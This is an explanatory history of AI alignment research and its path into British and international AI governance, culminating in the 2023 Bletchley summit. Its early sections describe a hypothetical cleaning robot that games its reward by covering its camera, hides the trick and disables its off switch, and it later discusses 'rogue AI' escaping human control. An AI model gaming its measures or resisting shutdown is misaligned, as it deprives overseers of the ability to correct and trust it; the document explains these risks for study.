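# How AI alignment moved from academic theory into global governance

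## Alignment research and its first contacts with governments, to 2022

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers, its users or society intend. A system is misaligned when it pursues something else, even if no one is harmed. Alignment is part of a wider field, AI safety, which also covers deliberate misuse and unreliability. Researchers in that field disagree about its limits. For decades only a few mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists worked on alignment. Governments took almost no notice of it before 2016, and up to 2022 they discussed it only briefly, in documents about other matters. By September 2026 the UN Security Council was meeting to discuss the loss of human control over AI.

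### The alignment problem

The usual illustration is a cleaning robot, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues used throughout "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). The robot's owner wants a clean house, but a computer cannot maximise that directly, so the designer needs a measurable stand-in. Suppose the robot earns one point for every hour in which its camera shows no mess, and a learning procedure searches for the behaviour that earns the most points.

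A cleaning robot might earn five points for eight hours of actual cleaning, because mess keeps turning up, but eight points for covering its camera. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system satisfies a measure but defeats the measure's purpose. The robot is doing exactly what the scoring rule rewards, so nothing has malfunctioned.

A better scoring rule solves only part of the problem. The robot may still knock over a vase because the direct route is quicker, and no designer can list in advance everything it should leave alone. Designers also seldom write down the whole goal. Machine learning systems learn much of their behaviour from examples or human feedback, and what they learn may match the designers' intention only in conditions like those of training. A robot that learned its methods on factory floors could be dangerous in an office.

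Greater capability can make this problem worse. A crude robot would never discover that covering the camera raises its score, but a more capable one might, and might also predict that its owner will switch it off on finding out. The trick earns two points, fewer than honest work, if the owner notices after two hours, and eight if the owner never notices. The highest-scoring plan therefore includes hiding the trick or disabling the switch. The robot doesn't need to be conscious or afraid to have this incentive, because a system that is off achieves less of almost any goal. Policymakers now use the term "loss of control" for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The example shows only that the incentive exists. Whether real training methods would produce systems that act on it was still a largely theoretical question in 2016.

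### From Wiener to a research agenda

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), raised the worry behind AI alignment in a 1960 essay. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) quotes Wiener's remark that machines "transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and takes the essay as a warning that capable machines may come to dominate people. Alignment researchers more often cite the essay's plainer point that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to interfere, its operators had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted.

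Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, asked what goals a designer could give a machine that can rewrite itself, so that the goals would remain good for people after the rewriting. In 2000 he founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in a 2008 essay he treated AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field to this work. Transformer, a news outlet, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for a good deal of AI safety research, though the article is critical of the field.

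The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a wider audience. Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment about a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips became the field's best-known image. In the book "Superintelligence" (2014), Bostrom asked whether anyone could still control a system that outperformed people at nearly every kind of thinking. Bostrom argued that great intelligence can serve almost any final aim, however trivial, and that very different aims give a system the same intermediate reasons to gather resources and avoid interference, as with the robot that guards its own switch.

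In "Human Compatible" (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, asked whether the field had been wrong from the start to build machines that maximise a fixed objective. He proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence of it. Such a machine has a reason to let its owner switch it off, because the owner's reaching for the switch suggests that something is going wrong. The argument requires an owner who judges fairly well and a machine that stays uncertain, since a machine confident that it knows better has an incentive to resist being switched off.

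"Concrete Problems" focused much more narrowly on which of these failures people could already study in ordinary machine learning systems. It named five problems, including three discussed above: side effects, reward hacking and behaviour in conditions unlike those of training. The other two were scalable oversight (supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money) and safe exploration (letting a system experiment without doing something dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the paper with turning a philosophical concern into a technical agenda. Government officials could also cite it without taking a view on superintelligence, and the White House cited it within months.

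The field was still small. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) called it a nascent community with no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger AI meetings. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

### The culture of the field

"Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the closest study of how so small a group sustained itself and why its ideas spread. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it as an ethnography, for which the researchers observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They studied how a group comes to agree on what counts as knowledge, and concluded that several overlapping circles had merged into one "epistemic community",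 a network of experts with shared values and methods whose advice policymakers may draw on.

Ahmed and colleagues trace three ideas that brought these circles together. The first is effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. The second is existential risk, along with the "longtermist" view that the far future deserves great moral weight. The third is AI safety, the practical work that the other two seem to lead to.

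Ahmed and colleagues then describe four mechanisms that sustain the community. The first is online forums combined with career advice. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads "Superintelligence", finds the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company, still reading the forums in the evening. The second is forecasting. *AI Development for the Public Interest* also noted how much of the field's work consisted of predicting AI capabilities over various time horizons. The third is research papers, many of which circulated outside the usual academic channels. Transformer describes LessWrong, a forum of the "rationalist" movement, as a gathering place for alignment researchers, and recounts that some saw no reason to publish elsewhere because everyone they wanted to reach was already working with them. The fourth is prize competitions, which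 pay people to work on problems the community considers important.

In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave large sums to the field before it collapsed along with the exchange. Ahmed and colleagues write that the community survived the collapse, and that its members' spread through companies, universities and policy organisations guaranteed it a continuing voice.

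The study has a point of view, and it appeared in a critical special issue of First Monday, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024). The issue's editors and two contributors make its stance plain in a Tech Policy Press interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Observing forums and prizes is a good way to learn how people join a community and come to agree with one another, but it provides much weaker evidence that forums or prizes led any official to act. Because the study begins from effective altruism, it also covers researchers who came to the problem by other routes, such as Russell, less fully.

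An earlier analysis, *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), found a different source of influence in six years of pressure by AI researchers and engineers on their employers and governments. Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, also used the idea of an epistemic community, but gave equal weight to bargaining power, arguing that companies had to listen because they were competing for scarce AI talent. On this account, researchers before 2020 had leverage in the labour market, which is most effective against an employer.

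### Safety and ethics

A second research community, AI ethics, formed in the same years. It centres on harms such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations began to adopt AI. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science, whereas alignment goes back to mid-century control theory and drew most of its later members from the community concerned with existential risk. In many cases the two communities had barely interacted.

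They also diagnose failure differently. A safety researcher considering the cleaning robot examines its scoring rule, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask who chose the rule, what the camera records about the household, and who used to be paid for the cleaning. Roytburg and Miller describe the contrast as one between control and justice, and set out each side's complaint about the other. Ethics researchers say that concern about speculative catastrophes draws talent, money and attention away from people whom AI systems are already harming. Safety researchers reply that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Both complaints can be true. The first matters more to governments because officials' time and research budgets are limited, although it assumes that work on one kind of harm does little for the other.

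To measure the separation, Roytburg and Miller took 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them with keywords and a language model filter, and mapped who had written with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. But by their own counts, about half the authors in the network (2,328 of 4,564) had a record that matched both vocabularies, so individuals were less clearly divided than the 83.1% figure suggests. The sample also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment work appeared. It seems clear that two clusters existed, but not that they were isolated from each other.

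### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

Two conferences organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risk, made long-term AI risk a respectable public topic. The first, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, brought together AI researchers from universities and companies with specialists in law, economics and ethics. It produced an open letter, later signed by thousands of people, that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and included a list of research priorities. Through the letter, mainstream researchers endorsed a version of the concern that Bostrom's book had raised only months earlier. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for a grant programme.

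The second meeting, also of researchers rather than governments, took place in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safeguards for genetic engineering in 1975. Participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Many dealt with familiar subjects such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity. But one was that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems should align with human values, and another was that planning for catastrophic or existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. The California legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution in 2018.

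### The White House report of 2016

The first substantial contact with a national government came between the two conferences. In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of public workshops and a new interagency group on AI. The Future of Life Institute reported that the first workshop covered law and governance, and the second AI for social good. It also reported that many speakers, especially at the first, wanted to prioritize near-term problems over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match or exceed a person at every kind of cognitive task. A June workshop covered safety and control, and its speakers included the first author listed on "Concrete Problems".

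The office also asked the public for comments and received 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints a selection on long-term questions, which shows the range of opinion but not how common such concerns were among the 161. Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics: scalable oversight, reward hacking, learning human values, and ways to interrupt a system that has an incentive to resist. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for work on aligning systems with their users' values. The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the discipline's main scientific society,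 stated that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, but in the same letter called for a funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", on the grounds that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system.

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Its covering letter calls it "very unlikely" that machines will match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. The report describes a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better successors, and acknowledges that in a dystopian version people could lose control of their destiny or become extinct. But it gives the government's assessment that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near-term policies are almost exactly the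 same whether or not the fears are justified. It says the best way to prepare for speculative risks is to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while funding some research on longer-term capabilities. It says it is prudent to give harmful superintelligence only "some attention".

That argument is better than a simple dismissal, but it assumes that preparing for an extreme risk requires nothing special, or nothing that takes long to build. If the risk calls for institutions or technical methods that take many years to develop, the two sets of policies will differ well before the danger is obvious. Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the low estimate of AI's effects had led to weak recommendations on transparency. MIRI, an organisation whose work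 by 2016 was to prevent an AI catastrophe, called the result "very promising" even though the text set its main concern aside, which suggests that it had come to expect little from governments.

Alignment research did appear in the report's chapter on fairness, safety and governance, which quotes the five problems from "Concrete Problems" at length, including the cleaning robot example. Recommendation 19 asks AI and safety professionals to work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". This was close to what the sceptical scientific society had asked for. The National Science and Technology Council treated the matter as ordinary engineering that should learn from aircraft, bridges and power plants, and kept it separate from its discussion of superintelligence.

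The same chapter also treats fairness and safety as related technical challenges. It gives an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. A model that learns to detect false names may find that unusual first names are often invented, and so reject the real names of people from a small ethnic minority, even though the data represent the population accurately. As with the cleaning robot, a reasonable measure produces a result that nobody wanted. Officials were drawing this connection just as fairness and safety researchers were settling into separate camps.

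President Obama said much the same in an interview with Wired that autumn. According to MIRI, he had told his national security team to worry about nearer threats, but saw some value in benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching, perhaps over three to five decades, so that a later generation could deal with it. The administration's next step, in December, was *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a White House report on the work that machines might take over.

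### Principles, growth and the British strategy

For the next six years, AI policy dealt mostly with jobs and growth, bias, privacy and statements of ethical principle. An expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, adopted its AI principles a month later with the support of 42 countries, and UNESCO's 193 member states agreed on a recommendation in November 2021. These texts share many principles, including fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy, robustness and human oversight, and none of them had the force of law. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, but it sorted systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or policing, and gave little attention to how capable a general system might become.

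Britain's main document of the period, the government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), fits this pattern with one exception. It opens with a "ten-year plan to make Britain a global AI superpower". Its three pillars cover investment, skills, data and computing power; the spread of AI through every sector and region; and governance meant to be both trusted and "pro-innovation". It cites more than £2.3 billion of public investment in AI since 2014. On regulation, it starts from the government's 2018 view that a blanket AI law would be inappropriate and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors, and it promises a White Paper to test whether that view still held. The risks it discusses at most length are bias, unfairness, lack of transparency and loss of privacy.

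The exception takes up a few paragraphs. In an early passage, "The longer term", the government concedes that AGI may sound like science fiction but says that concern about "non-human-aligned systems" is "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". Its "first focus" would be on systems that already existed, but it also took the "firm stance" that it should watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer development in a "human-aligned direction". The most direct sentence, near the end, says that the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Five years earlier, the White House had described a dystopia and advised against letting it drive policy, whereas British officials were now stating a position in the researchers' own vocabulary.

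In the notes to the online edition of its *National AI Strategy*, the UK government cites two sources for its claim about the fringes. One is a 2016 article in Technology Review, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", and the other is Russell's *Human Compatible*. Russell also co-wrote the article, so both references lead to the same prominent academic rather than to the forums that Ahmed and colleagues studied. Two footnotes prove little about who persuaded whom in Whitehall, but they do show that officials considered Russell a safe authority to cite.

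The UK government made a modest commitment to find out more about long-term AI risk, which is the subject of the last two of the ten actions under the governance pillar. The Office for AI, a small policy unit, would coordinate work across departments to assess "long term AI safety and risks", for example by finding out how much technical expertise the government had. Officials would also work with national security, defence and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The summary table adds a plan for "horizon scanning" within six months, to make the government more aware of AI safety, and puts the work on catastrophic risks in the slowest category, twelve months and beyond. None of these plans placed requirements on companies.

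In Washington, meanwhile, "safety" had come to mean something different. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, made "Safe and Effective Systems" its first principle. As Wang explains, the principle covered independent audits, narrow limits on the use of data and protection from harms such as discrimination, all under a technology's normal operating conditions. It did not cover extinction or runaway systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and in the spring of 2023 researchers and company leaders signed open letters that used "safety" to mean protection from those risks.

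## Britain in 2023: from open letters to the Bletchley summit

In July 2022 British ministers asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks" from AI, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. Sixteen months later a prime minister from the same party brought 27 other countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park to discuss, in large part, dangers from AI systems that did not yet exist. Most of the change came between the end of March and mid-June 2023.

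### March: a white paper and a letter

On 29 March the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the White Paper promised in its 2021 strategy. Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that the government did not intend to legislate at first, because rushing to do so could put undue burdens on businesses. Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, would apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, to uses of AI in their own sectors. They would have no legal duty to do so at first. Officials also thought it too soon to decide how to divide legal responsibility between the companies that build general-purpose models and the businesses that use them.

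Long-term risk came up in a box on risk assessment. The government planned a central team to keep a register of AI risks that no single regulator covered. Its examples of "high impact but low probability" risks were existential risk from artificial general intelligence and the use of AI in biological threats. The government then explained that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. In a response published by CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, a researcher called the mention "encouraging", though in practice the government was offering only to add the risk to a register.

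A week earlier the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, had published an open letter, and newspapers covered it at almost the same time as the White Paper. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Citing the Asilomar principles, they asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern machine learning, signed early, and the list eventually passed 30,000 names.

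Many people in industry dismissed the pause as unenforceable, according to Perrigo's TIME report, *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023). AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known critique of large language models also attacked it. They replied within days that AI was already causing harm, and that this harm came from companies' choices, not from imagined digital minds. No leading laboratory paused, and the British government never asked any of them to.

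### April and May: Hogarth, the taskforce and Downing Street

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-wrote an annual survey of the AI industry, made the case at greater length in "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", published in the Financial Times on 13 April. He argued that a handful of companies were racing towards a technology they could not predict or control, that alignment research was lagging far behind, and that no democratic body was supervising any of it.

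Eleven days later ministers announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, like the one behind ChatGPT, that developers adapt to many tasks. The taskforce's first brief drew little from Hogarth's essay. Ministers based the taskforce on the unit that had procured Britain's covid vaccines, and they wanted it to help the country build and adopt foundation models safely, with some domestic capability. On 18 June they made Hogarth its chair, and safety research in preparation for a summit became its most urgent job.

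By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its advisory board included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The alignment researcher David Krueger was helping to plan its research. The taskforce is better evidence of the researchers' influence than anything in the White Paper. Within five months, a fund for national competitiveness had become largely a fund for studying dangerous capabilities, under a chairman who had publicly called for the race to slow down.

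Prime Minister Rishi Sunak changed how he talked about the subject between the announcement of the funding and Hogarth's appointment. According to the Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023), a Reuters report, he met the heads of three leading AI companies on 24 May, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei was also first author of "Concrete Problems". The joint statement afterwards, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", as well as voluntary safety measures that the companies were considering.

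The statement commits Sunak to very little. It records that existential threats were discussed but gives no view of how likely they were, and Sunak still described the White Paper's flexible approach as the right one. But the statement gave existential risk more prominence than the White Paper had eight weeks earlier, where it appeared as an example in a box about a risk register. Downing Street now listed it after matters that ministers already dealt with every week.

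On 30 May, six days after the meeting, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, who had left Google a few weeks earlier to speak freely.

The second open letter, the extinction statement, was easier for politicians to endorse than the first. To endorse the first, a government would have had to stop some of the world's most valuable companies from doing something specific. The extinction statement contains no policy, mechanism or date, so a minister could agree with it and decide later what that agreement required. Sunak responded within a day or so that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. The Carnegie Endowment's *Generative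 AI Poses Challenges for Europe* (2023) notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement's words about extinction in a major speech that September.

### June to October: preparing a summit

On 7 June, during a visit to Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would hold the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. Five days later he told an audience at London Tech Week that he wanted the country to be the geographical home of AI safety regulation, and said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to give the government "early or priority access" to their models. The consultation on the White Paper was still open. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank concerned with extreme risks, wrote in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) that much had happened since March, including heightened concern about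 risks to society as a whole.

Ritchie and colleagues point out that a House of Lords committee had proposed a summit in 2018, well before the alarm of 2023, to be held in London by the end of 2019. The committee wanted Britain to convene talks on the ethical use of AI. It had considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Sunak took up the committee's ambition for Britain but put superintelligent machines at the centre of the summit.

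On 26 October, a week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech that Gill (2023) summarises in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Sunak said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and to carry out cyber-attacks and fraud. He also said that a superintelligence might one day cause human extinction, though there was not yet cause for alarm. He promised that the taskforce would grow into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and proposed an expert panel modelled on the one that reports to governments on climate change.

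The government still had economic aims for AI. Sunak opened the speech with the technology's opportunities, and in the accompanying discussion paper, which Gill quotes, officials described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust that would deny people its benefits. Donelan made the same argument at a reception at Google DeepMind on the eve of the summit. Perrigo reports that she called missing out on AI's opportunities the biggest risk of all, and argued that the health service and the transport network would never adopt the technology if people became too frightened. This argument made it much easier for a pro-innovation government to take up safety, because ministers could treat it as a condition of growth.

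### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit opened on 1 November at the country house where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. That day the UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which participating governments had agreed beforehand. It lists 28 countries and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

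The fourth paragraph, on frontier AI, covers alignment. The signatories accept that substantial risks may arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They say these risks exist partly because the models' capabilities are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict. They also acknowledge a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

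For alignment researchers, this was a remarkable sentence to find in a text that both the United States and China endorsed. It is also cautious. The risks "may" arise, and the governments leave "human intent" undefined, so a reader can't tell whether a system should follow its developer, its user or society at large. The governments attribute the risks to people not understanding the models well enough, a milder explanation than the researchers' argument that a capable system could have an incentive to resist correction. The text does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence", although Sunak had spoken of extinction six days earlier.

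The paragraph before it covers more familiar concerns, including human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content. The signatories affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing all of them, but call work on frontier AI risks "especially urgent". A government could quote whichever paragraph suited its domestic audience.

The signatories resolved to keep cooperating on frontier risks, to build a shared scientific understanding of them, and to develop their own "risk-based policies", which might vary with national circumstances. They promised to support an international research network on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024. They also affirmed that companies developing frontier models have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing and other measures, and encouraged those companies to be open about their plans.

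No signatory agreed to pass a law, limit the training of any model, set a threshold of danger or submit to inspection. The text even recommends that countries consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which was Britain's own position in March. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) describes the signatories as having agreed to work together to regulate AI development, which goes further than the text does. Campaigners had hoped for much more. *Taking control* (2023), published the month before, proposed, among other outcomes for the summit, an agreement in principle to limit the further scaling-up of AI and to require proof that very advanced systems were safe before anyone developed or deployed them.

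### Who came and what they discussed

About 150 people attended, including ministers, company heads, academics and a few representatives of civil society. The meeting had a wider reach than earlier forums on AI. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counts nine participating countries that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. They included Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and, most importantly, China.

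Inviting China was Sunak's riskiest diplomatic decision. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defends the invitation in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argues that principles could not be called global without China's signature, and that excluding China would not have slowed its AI development. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, insisted at the opening session that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI.

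Frank sorts the discussions into four kinds of risk:

- **Misuse,** mainly by people or groups outside government, for instance to make biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks. Frank notes that the talk of cyber-attacks left out states, although in Washington China was a main concern on exactly that subject.
- **Unexpected capabilities,** since developers often cannot predict what a larger model will be able to do. Delegates seemed fairly confident that testing, and more openness towards governments, would manage this.
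- **"Rogue AI",** meaning systems that form goals at odds with their instructions and escape human control.
- **Effects on society** as AI spreads, such as discrimination, lost jobs, disinformation and the concentration of wealth in a few companies.

The third kind is the alignment problem, which worried the delegates less than it had the signatories of the open letters. According to CSIS, the delegates regarded current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and as no existential risk, and resolved to define a set of decisions that nobody should hand over to an AI system. Frank compares this with a July 2023 post by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who wrote that no one yet knew how to steer a superintelligent system or stop it from going rogue. They thought the usual method of training models on people's judgements of their answers would probably fail once the models outperformed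 the people judging, and they gave themselves until 2027 to find a better one. The two positions are compatible, because the delegates were judging the models of 2023 and OpenAI's researchers were thinking about later ones. Governments had recognised the problem but did not yet need to act on it.

The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is more urgent in tone, describing misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". Because it is the host's account of the meeting, it is weaker evidence of what everyone thought than a text they all endorsed. Martin, who attended, remembers a polite but fundamental disagreement. Some participants saw existential risk as looming. Others, including Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, thought the dangers were modest, and a third group, including Martin, regarded AI as a series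 of separate and manageable security problems.

### The agreement on testing

On the second day, a smaller group went further than the Declaration by agreeing on a plan for governments to help test new models before release. The group consisted of ten countries, the European Union, and companies including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. The governments agreed to develop their own capacity for testing and safety research, "depending on their circumstances", and the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models.

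Sunak presented this as the summit's main achievement. Perrigo pointed out at the time that it was hard to say what was new, since three of the companies had already promised the British government access in June. Sunak also did not explain whether testers would receive a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or would only send it questions as a customer does. The difference matters a great deal for testing alignment, because a tester who has the weights can examine how the model produces its answers.

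According to *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment*, some British officials had hoped that other countries would agree to strengthen Britain's taskforce so that it could test models from around the world. But Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, used the summit to announce a separate American institute.

Several participants wanted stricter rules, and the UK government recorded their proposals for discussion at the next summits, in South Korea and France. The proposals included making the companies' voluntary promises legally binding, presuming a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and having governments start their tests early in a model's training. Some of the pause letter's demands had thus reached the agenda of an intergovernmental meeting.

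### The objection from civil society

Most of the civil society organisations that travelled to London for the summit were not invited to Bletchley Park and gathered at the British Library instead. Britain's Trades Union Congress helped organise an open letter to Sunak in which more than 100 organisations and individuals called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that it shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. Some campaigners were admitted but were also dissatisfied. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked Perrigo why a global conversation included mostly American and British groups.

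They objected partly to the choice of subject. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, an article for the Berlin-based group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh accepts that governments should consider speculative dangers. But Marsh argues that catastrophic risk already had rich backers and easy access to the press, while people whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a welfare payment have neither, and that governments should correct this imbalance. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day, when she asked whether it is not existential for an elderly man if a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan.

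The other part of the criticism concerned the companies' influence. Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute in New York, described to Perrigo "a complete industry capture of this conversation" and warned that rules written on the industry's terms would entrench the largest firms. AlgorithmWatch later developed the charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, which argues that talk of extinction distracted policymakers from proven harms. The article overstates the contrast with earlier years. It claims that American government documents, for instance from 2016, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, but the White House report of October 2016 did mention human extinction.

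The organisers had two replies. In an interview quoted by Marsh, Donelan argued that other international discussions already covered AI in general and that nobody had done "in-depth work" solely on the frontier. This was broadly true of governments, but Marsh answers that well-funded organisations elsewhere in the field were working on little else. The organisers also argued, in the chair's summary, that addressing frontier risks and existing harms are "not mutually exclusive". They could point to the third paragraph of the Declaration and to the sessions on bias, elections and inequality. Kak herself thought the scope had widened late in the preparations, and she welcomed the change.

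Researchers can partly test whether one concern crowds out the other. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

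This is good evidence about public opinion, but the critics were mainly worried about ministers and officials, who have time to work on far fewer problems than the public can worry about. Martin, who is not a critic of the summit, recalls a precedent that supports their concern. In the early years of cybersecurity, governments prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came and paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that criminals and spies exploited daily.

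The charge of capture is harder to settle. Companies had privileged access to Sunak in May and to the second day's session in November, and they left with no binding obligations. But they disagreed among themselves. Meta sent LeCun and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to argue that the fears were exaggerated, while the heads of three of its competitors had signed the extinction statement. The idea that AI might escape control also predated these firms' commercial interest in AI by decades. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* makes a different criticism, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It compares the summit with the G7's and the OECD's first work on generative AI and finds that all of them dealt mostly with managing risks, gave the public a small role, and hardly asked what purposes the technology should serve.

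### Crisis and threat as an explanation

In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025), of the University of Edinburgh, asks why British AI policy changed. Cheung examines the government's approach before and after the well-known generative models arrived in late 2022 and early 2023, using methods from policy studies that give weight to ideas. The analysis treats policymaking as a contest shaped by actors, interests and ideas. The "frame", or the way a problem is described, matters a great deal because it suggests who is in danger and who should act.

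Cheung finds that Britain changed course in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to the interests of humanity as a whole. The White Paper, which left AI to existing regulators, helps explain why that framing would matter. If a hiring tool discriminates, it has identifiable victims who can complain to an existing regulator. No regulator is responsible for a threat to everyone, so it becomes a problem for the prime minister, and the White Paper's system looks incomplete. Cheung also concludes that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology has become a distinct kind of power, which can soften the technology's effects or make them worse.

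In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, Cheung (2024) explains why this should worry even people who don't object to safety research. Officials who act for "the public" must first decide who that is, and a vague answer can make whatever they already wanted to do seem legitimate. Cheung cites Hollywood writers and newspaper staff, whose complaints about generative AI concerned specific, immediate problems rather than extinction.

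Cheung's account fits the sequence of events well, especially the taskforce's change of purpose. It is harder to show that the frame alone caused those events. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were real advances that might have alarmed ministers without any open letter, and officials had already said in 2021 that they took non-aligned AI seriously. Gill adds that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, may have seen the summit as his best chance of a legacy. But Gill also thinks Sunak sincerely believed in the cause, since a summit on AI was unlikely to win votes.

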